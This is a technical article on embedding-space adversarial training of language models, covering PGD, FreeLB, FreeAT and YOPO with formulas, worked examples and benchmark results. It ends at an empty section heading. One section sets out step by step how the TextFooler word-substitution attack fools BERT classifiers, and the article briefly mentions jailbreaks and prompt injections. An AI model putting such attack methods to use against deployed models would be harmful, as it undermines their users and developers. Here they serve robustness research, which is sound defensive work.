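# Adversarial training of language models in embedding space: FreeLB, FreeLB++, SMART, TAVAT and R3F

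## Training against worst-case changes to word embeddings

Embedding-space adversarial training fine-tunes a language model while deliberately changing the vectors that represent the input words. The training procedure chooses the changes that make the model's output as wrong as possible within a fixed size limit. Researchers first used the method to make text classifiers more accurate on ordinary text, then to defend them against inputs reworded to fool them, and more recently to make chat models harder to misuse.

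A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table that covers the whole vocabulary. In BERT, the 2018 Google model behind much of this research, each embedding has 768 entries. A text of n tokens enters the network as a matrix X with n rows, one embedding per row.

Fine-tuning continues training a model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text, using labelled examples of one task, such as telling favourable film reviews from hostile ones. The loss measures how wrong the output is on one example, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to a set of numbers lists how fast the loss changes as each number changes. Ordinary training computes the gradient with respect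 to the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and moves the weights a small step against it. This takes one pass, which consists of one forward computation, from input to loss, and one backward computation, from loss to gradient.

The backward pass can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings. This gradient gives the direction in which a small shift of the embeddings increases the loss the most.

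### The objective and the search

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training for image classifiers as a single problem with two nested parts. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, which introduced a training method of that name, state it for language models:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

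For a text with embeddings X and correct label y, the inner maximisation in the formula holds the weights θ fixed and finds the perturbation δ, no larger than the radius ε, that raises the loss L most. The outer minimisation then searches for weights that make the average of these worst-case losses over the training data small. If training succeeds and the worst-case loss is small for every text, no perturbation within the radius can make the model predict the wrong label, though larger ones still might.

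The size of δ is its Frobenius norm, the ordinary Euclidean length of all its entries strung together:

$$\|\delta\|_F=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j}\delta_{ij}^2}$$

The limit therefore applies to all tokens in the text together. If a radius of 0.15 is split equally among 40 tokens, each embedding moves by 0.15/√40, or about 0.024. The search may also move a single token's embedding by the full 0.15 and leave the others unchanged. Some work uses the maximum norm instead, which caps every entry separately.

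Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), run uphill. It repeats the following update K times:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|_F}\right),\qquad g(\delta_t)=\nabla_\delta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),y\big)$$

Each ascent step treats the loss as locally linear. Under this approximation, the step of length α that raises the loss most is along the gradient, so the formula divides the gradient by its length and multiplies it by the step size α. The projection Π leaves δ unchanged if it is inside the allowed ball and otherwise multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖, which shrinks it back to the edge.

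For QNLI, a question-answering task, Zhu and colleagues used ε = 0.15, α = 0.1 and K = 2. Suppose, for simplicity, that the search starts at zero. The first step produces a perturbation of length 0.1. If the second gradient points the same way, the length grows to 0.2 and projection cuts it to 0.15. If the second gradient is perpendicular to the first, the length grows to about 0.14, so projection leaves it unchanged.

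To test how well PGD approximates the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The searches ended in different places, but their final losses clustered tightly. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues ran searches from 100 random starts on RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, with a radius of 1% of the norm of X, and the searches converged to almost the same loss. Neither result rules out an isolated, much worse perturbation that gradients do not lead to, but such points seem hard to find. Both experiments ran each search for many steps, which would take too much computation in most training procedures.

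### From pixels to words

The fast gradient sign method, the version of the search that needs the least computation, comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In that paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that invisible changes to an image can change a classifier's answer because networks behave almost linearly. If each of n inputs moves by ε in the harmful direction and the weights have average magnitude m, the activation changes by εmn, which is large when n is large. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its changes mostly cancel out. The method moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, which is a single ascent step under the maximum norm. Earlier methods needed a computationally intensive optimisation for every image. Training on examples made with the fast gradient sign method cut a network's error on attacked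 handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Words are discrete, so text can't be altered by tiny amounts the way an image can. An attacker can replace "good" with "fine", but no word lies a thousandth of the way between them, so the loss has no gradient with respect to the choice of word. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, add that people notice a changed word more easily than a changed pixel, which further limits an attacker's options.

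That leaves trial and error with real substitute words, which is slow. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, point out that one round of an ordinary synonym search queries the model once for every synonym of every word. This is too slow for adversarial training, which needs fresh examples throughout because each change of the weights makes the old ones less relevant. Their method still uses real words but ranks the synonyms by how far each lies along the gradient. One backward computation then replaces a whole round of queries, and the attack runs about 20 times faster than earlier ones. Training in embedding space saves more time by not requiring the shifted vector to match any word.

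Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, were, as far as they knew, the first to use adversarial training to improve a text model. They worked with a recurrent network, the dominant design before BERT. Their perturbation is a single step that goes straight to the edge of the ball:

$$r_{\text{adv}}=-\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s\log p(y\mid s)$$

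Here s is the sequence of embeddings and g is the gradient of the log-probability of the right label. The minus sign is there because the perturbation should lower that log-probability. The method is PGD with K = 1 and α = ε, started from zero, so it needs no projection. The training objective adds the loss on the perturbed text to the loss on the clean text.

A perturbation of fixed length matters less when the embeddings are long, so training could make it harmless by inflating the embeddings. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues rescaled every coordinate to mean zero and variance one across the vocabulary, weighting words by their frequency. The rescaling also makes it easier to compare the radius ε with the size of the input. They found that ε = 5 did well on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that average 239 words, with embeddings of 256 entries. A typical normalised review then has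 a norm of about √(239 × 256), or 247, so the perturbation is roughly 2% of it. Zhu and colleagues did not require normalisation, so their radii depend on the scale of each model's embeddings.

On IMDB, the single step lowered the test error from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random perturbations of the same size, applied to the same labelled reviews, lowered it only to 7.20%. Virtual adversarial training, a variant that penalises changes in the model's output and so can also use unlabelled reviews, lowered it to 5.91%.

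Miyato and colleagues described the method as "no longer intended as a defense", because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an outside attacker presumably cannot access the embedding layer. They offered it only as a regulariser to reduce overfitting. Zhu and colleagues later took the fact that perturbed embeddings match no word as a sign of strength.

### How a word-substitution attack proceeds

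The adversary is usually a program that replaces words. The best-known example is TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). It needs only the model's predicted label and confidence score, without access to the weights or gradients.

The program first deletes each word in turn and measures how much the prediction changes, to rank the words by importance. It skips function words such as "the" and starts with the most important of the rest. For that word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms from a separate table of word vectors built for finding synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and uses a second model to discard any that change the sentence's meaning too much. It then queries the classifier with each remaining candidate. If any of them flip the answer, it picks the one that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the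 candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word. The search is greedy, so it never revises an earlier swap.

This attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, using an average of 1,134 queries per review. Repeating the search for all 25,000 training reviews would take about 28 million forward passes per epoch, while one ascent step on the embeddings of every review takes 25,000 passes.

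Researchers still use word substitution to test classifiers, as in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), but it is now one attack among many. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) lists it alongside jailbreaks, which get a chat model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, and prompt injections, which plant instructions in text the model processes.

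### Whether the ball contains the substitutions

Zhu and colleagues call their embedding adversary "strictly stronger" than a text-based one because it can change embeddings in ways that no text could. That much is true. But to be strictly stronger it must also be able to do everything the text adversary can, and this depends on the radius. Suppose an attacker replaces the words at a set of positions I. In embedding space the replacement is a perturbation of size

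$$\|\delta\|_F=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i\in I}\|v(w_i')-v(w_i)\|_2^2}$$

where v(w) is the embedding of the old word and v(w′) that of the new one. The embedding adversary can reproduce the attack only if this number is at most ε. Five swaps at a distance of 1 each already require a radius of 2.24. A substitute that the tokenizer cuts into more pieces than the original changes the number of rows in X, and then no δ of any size reproduces it.

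Zhu and colleagues chose radii from 0.15 to 0.6 for eight of their tasks and 0.01 for a ninth. The distances between real tokens can be larger. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT-tiny, a small version of BERT, to its nearest neighbour. In the maximum norm, the median is 0.106 and the minimum 0.030. Euclidean distance is never smaller than maximum-norm distance and is often several times larger, so in that model a radius of 0.01 would reach no other token, and 0.15 might or might not reach the nearest one. Attackers also seldom limit themselves to the nearest token or to one word. TextFooler accepts synonyms with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, which allows a distance of up to √(2 − 1.4), or 0.77, between vectors of length one, by the conversion in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). TextFooler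 measures similarity in its own table of word vectors, so two words that are close there may be far apart in the embeddings of the model under attack.

None of these figures carries over directly from one model to another, because a radius means little unless it is compared with the distances between that model's word embeddings. In a toy classifier with about 10,000 words, *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) finds that a maximum-norm radius of just 0.005 overlaps the distances between synonyms. For BERT-type classifiers, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, argue that word swaps often move embeddings past the limit, into regions that training never covered.

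So when the radius is small, neither adversary can make all the changes the other can. The text attacker moves a few embeddings a long way, while the embedding adversary moves the embeddings at every position a short way at once. These short moves can do damage because their effects add up, as Goodfellow argued, but they usually do not turn one word into another. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) describes mapping perturbed embeddings back to the closest token and recovering the original tokens, even though the vectors had changed substantially. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes a similar finding to the sparsity of the embedding space, where some 100,000 tokens in more than a thousand dimensions leave a wide empty region around each token.

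A larger radius would include more substitutes, but also a lot of space that contains no words. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, criticize the ball for both problems. They replace it with the convex hull of a word's synonyms, the set of all weighted averages of their embeddings. This is the smallest convex set that includes every substitute. For a recurrent network on IMDB, accuracy under a genetic-algorithm attack was 1.0% after ordinary training, 20.1% after training with Miyato's ball and 79.0% with the hull.

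The gap is partly due to the defender using the attacker's own synonym list. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) withheld that list from the defender and attacked BERT classifiers of news articles with TextFooler. Without it, accuracy under attack with the hull fell from 39.0% to 28.2%, below the 31.6% that FreeLB achieved with a plain ball. Although a ball fits the substitutions poorly, the defender doesn't need to guess which words an attacker will choose.

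*SecPO* (2026) reports a negative result outside classification, from training an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model to resist prompt injections. The embedding attack added ten continuous vectors to the injected text as a substitute for searching over tokens, which takes more compute. None of the six configurations did better than training on a fixed set of written injections.

### Three measures of success

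A claim that one of these methods "works" can refer to any of three quantities. One is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly, which Miyato and colleagues set out to improve.

Embedding-space robustness concerns the quantity that the inner maximisation targets. Zhu and colleagues measure it as the largest increase in loss within the radius:

$$\Delta L_{\max}(X,\epsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),y\big)-L\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)$$

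They estimate the maximum with 2,000 PGD steps, far more than any training run uses, and only on texts that all the compared models classify correctly. A smaller maximum means a more robust model.

Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that a model still classifies correctly after a specific attack. It also depends on the limits placed on the attack, so figures from papers with different limits should not be ranked together. Li and colleagues allowed attackers at most 50 synonyms per word, limited the number of queries, and let them change no more than 10% of the words in a film review or 30% in a news item. With these limits, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on news to 19.1%, while Jin and colleagues had reported 12.5%.

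A model can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, Zhu and colleagues' PGD-trained model scored 70.8 on clean text, against 69.9 for the ordinarily trained model, but its median increase in loss was about 21 times as large. On MRPC, a paraphrase test, FreeLB cut the median increase to roughly a third but lowered the clean score from 91.7 to 91.2. The increases varied enormously from text to text, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

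### The price of the search

An ordinary training step takes one pass. PGD uses one pass for each of its K ascent steps and one more to compute the gradient with respect to the weights at the final perturbation, for a total of K + 1. With K = 3, a fine-tuning run that would otherwise take one day takes about four. Zhu and colleagues describe the increase as an order of magnitude, which fits searches of around ten steps better than the two or three they used.

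Plain PGD wastes much of this work. The backward pass in each ascent step could also produce the gradient of the weights with almost no extra computation, but PGD uses only the gradient of the embeddings until the search is over.

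## How FreeLB reuses the gradient of every ascent step

A backward pass starts at the loss and works back through the network one layer at a time. Take a linear layer that multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W to produce h′ = hW, and suppose the pass has already reached G, the gradient of the loss with respect to h′. Two products follow:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=G\,W^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=h^{\top}G$$

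The layer below uses the product on the left, which becomes the gradient for the perturbation at the bottom of the network. The product on the right is the gradient for this layer's weights. Both products use G, so one backward pass can compute both gradients. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains this in terms of the chain-rule components that the two gradients share.

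Zhu and colleagues describe the overhead of the weight gradient as almost nothing, which slightly understates it. A linear layer takes one matrix product going forward and two going back, so skipping the weight gradient during the search saves about a third of each pass. Getting the weight gradient later from a separate pass would still take three times as much computation as getting it during the search.

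PGD uses only the last weight gradient because Mądry and colleagues want to reduce the worst-case loss. Under suitable conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary weight gradient at the perturbation that maximizes the loss. No such result covers the earlier perturbations in the search.

Two methods for image classifiers used those points anyway: FreeAT, or free adversarial training, from *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), and YOPO, from *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", adapted the idea to language models.

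| Method | Full passes per batch | Weight gradients used | Weight updates per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with K ascent steps | K + 1 | the last one | 1 |
| FreeAT with K replays | K | each one separately | K |
| YOPO-m-n | m, each followed by n cheap updates of δ | the sum of all m | 1 |
| FreeLB-K | K | the average of all K | 1 |

Some papers, including *Fast is better than free* (2020), don't count PGD's final pass, so they estimate that PGD takes K times as much computation as ordinary training.

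### FreeAT and the stale-gradient objection

FreeAT updates the weights and the perturbation together, from the same backward pass. For an image x, weights θ and learning rate τ, each step is:

$$\begin{aligned}\theta_t&=\theta_{t-1}-\tau\,\nabla_\theta L\big(f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x+\delta_{t-1}),y\big)\\ \delta_t&=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\delta_{t-1}+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L\big(f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x+\delta_{t-1}),y\big),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\Big)\end{aligned}$$

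One ascent step per image would be a weak search for an adversarial perturbation, so FreeAT trains on each batch several times in a row. It divides the number of epochs by the number of replays to keep the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. The search on each new batch starts from the perturbation left over from the previous one.

On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues trained a network using FreeAT with eight replays in 785 minutes, compared with 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the FreeAT network classified 46.8% of the images correctly and the PGD-trained network 45.8%. On ImageNet, FreeAT with four replays was less accurate than two-step PGD under a 100-step attack, at 31.8% against 36.3%, but PGD took about three and a half times as long to train. FreeAT is still used for image classifiers. *Defense That Attacks*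 (2025) trains its robust models with it, and *SORA* (2026) includes it as a baseline with eight replays.

Zhu and colleagues criticize FreeAT for using stale gradients, a term from distributed training, where a machine may compute a gradient for weights that other machines have since changed. FreeAT chooses δ_t to raise the loss of a network with weights θ_{t−1}, but the next pass applies it to a network with weights θ_t. Similarly, it updates the weights to θ_t to reduce the loss at δ_{t−1}, but by then the perturbation has moved to δ_t. Larger steps make the mismatch worse.

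It is unclear how much this matters in fine-tuning, where weight updates are very small. For example, Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ on the paraphrase test MRPC. FreeAT scored below both PGD and FreeLB on all eight tasks where they compared the three, but the replays could also have caused this. When Shafahi and colleagues trained image classifiers on replayed batches without any perturbation, clean accuracy dropped sharply if the number of replays was large.

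Another reason to wait before updating the weights is momentum, a running average of past gradients that many optimisers use. Zhang and colleagues warn that the network overfits badly if momentum builds up over several versions of one batch instead of over different batches.

*Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020) also supports simultaneous updates. It derives bounds for minimax problems that predict better results on new data when both sides update simultaneously with similar learning rates. Fine-tuning hardly fits that condition, because the learning rate for the weights is tiny, while every ascent step has length α however small the gradient is.

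### YOPO's updates through the first layer

YOPO stands for "you only propagate once". It exploits the fact that the perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. Write f₀ for that layer, J(δ) for the matrix of its derivatives at x + δ, and p for the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. By the chain rule, the gradient for the perturbation is J(δ)ᵀp. Computing p takes a full pass, but J(δ) involves only one layer. YOPO therefore computes p once, freezes it, and makes n cheap updates:

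$$\delta^{s+1}=\delta^{s}+\alpha\,J(\delta^{s})^{\top}p,\qquad s=0,\dots,n-1$$

After each update, YOPO keeps δ within the radius. It then recomputes p with another full pass and repeats the whole cycle m times, adding up the weight gradients as it goes and updating the weights once at the end. Zhang and colleagues derive the scheme by treating the network's layers as time steps and applying Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result in control theory that gives conditions for an optimal sequence of actions.

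On CIFAR-10 with a larger network, YOPO-5-3 reached 48.0% accuracy under a 20-step attack after 476 minutes of training. PGD with ten steps took 2,713 minutes to reach 47.0%, and FreeAT with eight replays took 667 minutes to reach the same accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues later got 48.0% from FreeAT on the same kind of network with ten replays.

The frozen p becomes less accurate with each cheap update. Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, bound the resulting error for a version of YOPO that trains on the best perturbation found. With positive constants A and B, the part due to the imperfect search has the form

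$$\mathcal{E}(m,n)=A\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{\ell}\Big)^{mn+1}+B\,(n-1)^2$$

where μ measures how strongly the loss curves downwards as the perturbation changes and ℓ limits how fast its gradient can change. The term with A shrinks as the total number of updates grows. The term with B comes from freezing p, so it is zero for n = 1 and grows quickly after that. For a fixed number of full passes, then, adding cheap updates helps only up to a point, and the experiments of Seidman and colleagues agree.

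Their proof requires the loss to curve downwards around each input. Even simple models can violate this, since the logistic loss of a linear classifier curves upwards. The proof also excludes ReLU, the activation function in many image classifiers, because its slope jumps at zero. Zhu and colleagues make the same objection about ReLU to the original derivation of YOPO. They add that if the first layer is linear, J is constant, so all n updates are identical and YOPO has taken one step n times as long.

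Zhang and colleagues describe FreeAT as essentially YOPO-m-1, apart from the timing of the weight update. By that standard, FreeLB is even closer to YOPO-m-1, since both accumulate the weight gradients and update the weights once. FreeLB differs mostly in details: ascent steps of fixed Euclidean length, a random start suited to embeddings, and a fixed dropout mask.

### The algorithm

For each batch B, FreeLB-K runs the second and third of these lines K times, for t = 1 to K, and the other two once:

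$$\begin{aligned}
\delta_0&=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\,u,\qquad u_{ij}\sim U(-\epsilon,\epsilon)\\
g_t&=g_{t-1}+\tfrac1K\,\mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\in B}\big[\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(X+\delta_{t-1}),y)\big],\qquad g_0=0\\
\delta_t&=\Pi_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_{t-1}+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(X+\delta_{t-1}),y)}{\|\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(X+\delta_{t-1}),y)\|_F}\right)\\
\theta&\leftarrow\theta-\tau\,g_K
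\end{aligned}$$

The top line starts δ at a random point by drawing each entry uniformly between −ε and ε and dividing by √N, where N is the number of entries in δ. The division keeps every possible draw within the radius. A typical draw has length ε/√3, or about 0.58ε, and with thousands of entries the length barely varies between draws.

The next line runs one pass at the current perturbation and adds 1/K of the weight gradient to a running total. Dividing by K keeps the weight update about as large as in ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues get the same effect by summing the gradients and dividing the initial learning rate by m.

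The ascent line uses the other gradient from the same pass for an ordinary PGD step. The weights stay fixed throughout the loop, so no gradient is computed from outdated weights. The last line then updates the weights once.

Unlike FreeAT, FreeLB does not reduce the number of epochs, so FreeLB-3 takes three times as many passes as ordinary fine-tuning. The "free" in its name refers to the weight gradients that PGD discards.

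With the published settings, projection rarely takes effect on some tasks. Zhu and colleagues note that the perturbation can reach the radius even when Kα is smaller than ε, because it starts from a random point. But on CoLA, which tests grammatical judgement, ε = 0.2, α = 0.025 and K = 3. A typical start has a length of about 0.115, and three steps straight outwards would bring it only to 0.19. On MRPC, where ε = 0.4, α = 0.04 and K = 3, the same calculation gives 0.35. For these two tasks, the radius matters mainly because it sets the size of the initial noise.

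### The averaged objective and the virtual batch

After t steps of length α, the perturbation can be no further than αt from its start, and projection keeps it within ε of the clean text. The search at step t is therefore confined to the region

$$\mathcal{I}_t=\{\delta:\ \|\delta-\delta_0\|_F\le\alpha t,\ \ \|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon\}$$

Zhu and colleagues treat δ_t as an approximate maximiser of the loss within this region. On that reading, FreeLB approximately solves

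$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\max_{\delta_t\in\mathcal{I}_t}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),y\big)\right]$$

The regions are nested, and the smallest, I₀, contains only the random start, so nothing is maximised there. All of them lie inside the full ball, so the average loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss that PGD approximates. A low average is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a low worst-case loss. Since losses are never negative, the loss at the last of K training points can be as much as K times the average.

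Averaging K weight gradients with the weights held fixed also gives the gradient of a batch K times as large, in which each text appears K times with different perturbations. This "virtual batch" is the large batch in FreeLB's name. In the notes to the code released with *Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) describe the copies as diversified examples at different distances from the clean input. The copies of a text share the same words and label, though, so they add much less information than K times as many texts would.

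FreeLB computes the last perturbation, δ_K, at the end of the final round, so it never enters the virtual batch. K passes therefore use one random start and K − 1 ascent steps. With K = 1, FreeLB would reduce to training on text with random noise. *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* (2025) gives three steps as FreeLB's default, of which two affect the weights. Zhu and colleagues used K = 2 on four of the eight tasks, so half of the virtual batch in those tasks was text with random noise and the other half had undergone a single ascent step.

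This also affects comparisons with PGD. Zhu and colleagues gave both methods the same α and K, so PGD trained on δ_K, one ascent step beyond any perturbation in FreeLB's batch, and used one more pass. To keep the number of passes equal, FreeLB-3 should be compared with two-step PGD.

### A worked example

As an example, suppose a linear classifier has two inputs and weights w = (3, 4), and the correct label is +1. Its margin on the perturbed input X + δ is w·(X + δ), which is positive when the classifier is right, and its logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). The example uses X = (0.2, 0.1), α = 0.1 and ε = 0.15, and the search starts at zero instead of at a random point.

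The clean margin is 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 1. The loss rises fastest in the direction opposite to w. Since w has length 5, the unit vector in that direction is (−0.6, −0.8). Each step of length 0.1 in that direction lowers the margin by 0.5. The second step would bring δ to a length of 0.2, so projection cuts it to 0.15 and the margin ends at 0.25 instead of 0.

| Pass | δ | Margin | Loss | Change in w per unit of learning rate |
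|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.313 | (0.054, 0.027) |
| 2 | (−0.06, −0.08) | 0.50 | 0.474 | (0.053, 0.008) |
| 3 | (−0.09, −0.12) | 0.25 | 0.576 | (0.048, −0.009) |
| Average | | | 0.454 | (0.052, 0.009) |

FreeLB-3 trains on the average loss over its three passes, which is 0.454. PGD with two steps makes the same three passes but trains only on the loss from the last one, which is 0.576.

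At the worst perturbation, the second input is negative (0.1 − 0.12 = −0.02), so a large second weight raises the loss there, and PGD reduces that weight. FreeLB averages the gradients, and the two easier points outweigh this effect, so it increases the weight instead and loses some of the correction needed for robustness.

Still, averaging loses little in this case. Multiplying each change in w by the inputs shows that, for the same learning rate, the two updates raise the margin at the worst perturbation almost equally, while FreeLB's update raises the clean margin by about 28% more. One reason is that the logistic loss already weights hard points more heavily. Its gradient scales each input by 0.27, 0.38 and 0.44 in the three passes, so even a plain average gives the worst point the largest influence.

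Easier points from early in the search can look more useful in a linear model than they are in a deep network, because a linear model has the same direction of greatest loss increase everywhere. In a deep network that direction can change during the search, so a point halfway through may provide little information about the worst case.

### What averaging costs and gains

The clean losses that Zhu and colleagues report in their robustness test fit this trade-off. On CoLA, the median clean loss was 0.0005 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.0007 after FreeLB and 0.0436 after PGD. On MRPC, the medians were 0.0019, 0.0027 and 0.0054, in the same order. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, FreeLB had the lowest of the three. PGD never trains on text close to the original, so its training does less to keep the clean loss low.

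Averaging did not make the models less robust in embedding space either. When Zhu and colleagues searched for the largest increase in loss around each text, the median increase was smaller for FreeLB than for PGD on all three tasks. One possible explanation is that PGD with few steps controls the loss at a single point and lets it vary sharply elsewhere. FreeLB lowers the loss at several points along the path. Zhu and colleagues cite work on image classifiers that found highly curved loss surfaces after few-step PGD training.

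The FreeLB paper also cites a theorem that a learning method whose output is unaffected by T transformations of the input can have a generalisation error (the gap between its error on training data and on new data) up to √T times smaller. FreeLB trains on perturbations of up to K different sizes and PGD on only one, so FreeLB might generalise better. For K = 3, its generalisation error would be at most about 1.7 times smaller.

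This argument needs perturbations of different sizes, but the published settings make them nearly the same size. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the ascent steps should usually start nearly perpendicular to the initial noise. On CoLA, the three training points would then lie at distances of about 0.115, 0.118 and 0.126 from the clean text. The perturbations would differ more in direction than in size, and each would consist mostly of the initial noise. Zhu and colleagues present the argument only as intuition, so the case for FreeLB depends more on the results.

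### Why the dropout mask must stay fixed

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero in each training pass, so that the network does not come to rely on any one of them. The mask is the list of values set to zero. Adversarial training usually omits dropout, but the standard recipe for fine-tuning RoBERTa includes it.

If every pass draws a new mask, each ascent step follows the loss gradient of a different network. The search computes δ₁ from the gradient under mask m₀, but the next pass evaluates it under m₁, where another direction might have been more harmful. Weight updates cause the same stale-gradient problem, but it is probably more serious with masks, since a new mask changes the network far more than one update at a fine-tuning learning rate does.

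Zhu and colleagues therefore draw one mask for each batch, use it in all K passes, and draw another for the next batch. Over many batches, the weights still learn to work under many masks. In PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, a programmer can get this effect by resetting the random seed before each pass, as a user suggests in *How to implement reusable dropout for freeLB in pytorch?*

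*Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports a similar problem in image classification, where simply reusing the attack's gradients made training unstable. It suggests that the cause was batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values by their mean and variance. The attack passes took these statistics from a running average and the training passes took them from the current batch, so the two kinds of pass ran through slightly different networks.

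Zhu and colleagues tested the fixed mask on RoBERTa-large. The table gives medians over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.61 (1.67) | 67.57 (1.30) | 90.69 (0.54) |
| FreeLB-3, new mask each pass | 87.14 (1.29) | 69.31 (1.16) | 90.93 (0.66) |
| FreeLB-3, fixed mask | 88.13 (1.21) | 71.12 (0.90) | 91.42 (0.72) |
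| YOPO-3-2 | 87.05 (1.36) | 70.40 (0.91) | 90.44 (0.62) |
| YOPO-3-3 | 87.05 (0.20) | 69.91 (1.16) | 90.69 (0.37) |

Fixing the dropout mask helped on all three tasks, but only the 1.8-point gain on CoLA clearly exceeds the variation between runs. The RTE development set has fewer than 300 examples, so the one-point gain there is about three more correct answers.

The fixed mask nevertheless accounts for all of FreeLB's advantage over PGD on these tasks. With a new mask for each pass, FreeLB scored slightly lower than PGD on RTE and CoLA and the same on MRPC. PGD scored 87.41 on RTE, 69.67 on CoLA and 90.93 on MRPC, and Zhu and colleagues used fixed masks in all their RoBERTa experiments apart from this test. The lower scores suggest that a consistent search matters more than variety in the virtual batch, since new masks make the copies more varied and should have helped if variety were the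 main benefit of a large batch.

### FreeLB compared with YOPO

To test YOPO fairly on language models, Zhu and colleagues had to redefine its "first layer". If that layer were linear, the updates computed through it alone would only have lengthened the step. They instead counted everything up to the output of the first of RoBERTa-large's 24 Transformer blocks as the first layer. They also divided the step size by n, the number of these updates, so that the perturbation moved the same total distance as in FreeLB.

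YOPO scored below FreeLB on all three tasks in the table, and on MRPC it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Raising n from 2 to 3 lowered the score on CoLA, left it unchanged on RTE and raised it slightly on MRPC.

On five other tasks, Zhu and colleagues ran YOPO without dividing the step size, which let the perturbation move up to n times as far, and the gaps between YOPO and FreeLB nearly closed. On MNLI, a large test of whether one sentence implies another, YOPO-3-2 scored 90.59 and FreeLB 90.61, and on QNLI the scores were 94.96 and 94.98. The largest gap was on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, where YOPO-3-3 scored 96.33 and FreeLB 96.79. Zhu and colleagues suggest the larger total step may explain why YOPO caught up.

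The comparison doesn't establish that YOPO is the worse method, because YOPO ran with settings chosen for FreeLB, and Zhu and colleagues left a full search over settings for both methods to later work. In these runs, YOPO's extra updates through the first block added computation but brought no measurable gain on any of the eight tasks. The result also weakly suggests that how far the perturbation moves deserves as much attention as how the training procedure uses its passes.

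## Why perturbed embeddings can raise accuracy on normal text

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports an experiment in which it raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) cites typical drops of about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet.

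Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to raise the clean accuracy of language models rather than their security, using adversarial training as Miyato and colleagues had with recurrent networks. Zhu and colleagues argue that a model whose output barely changes when its embeddings shift should also do better on new text.

### The gains on ordinary test sets

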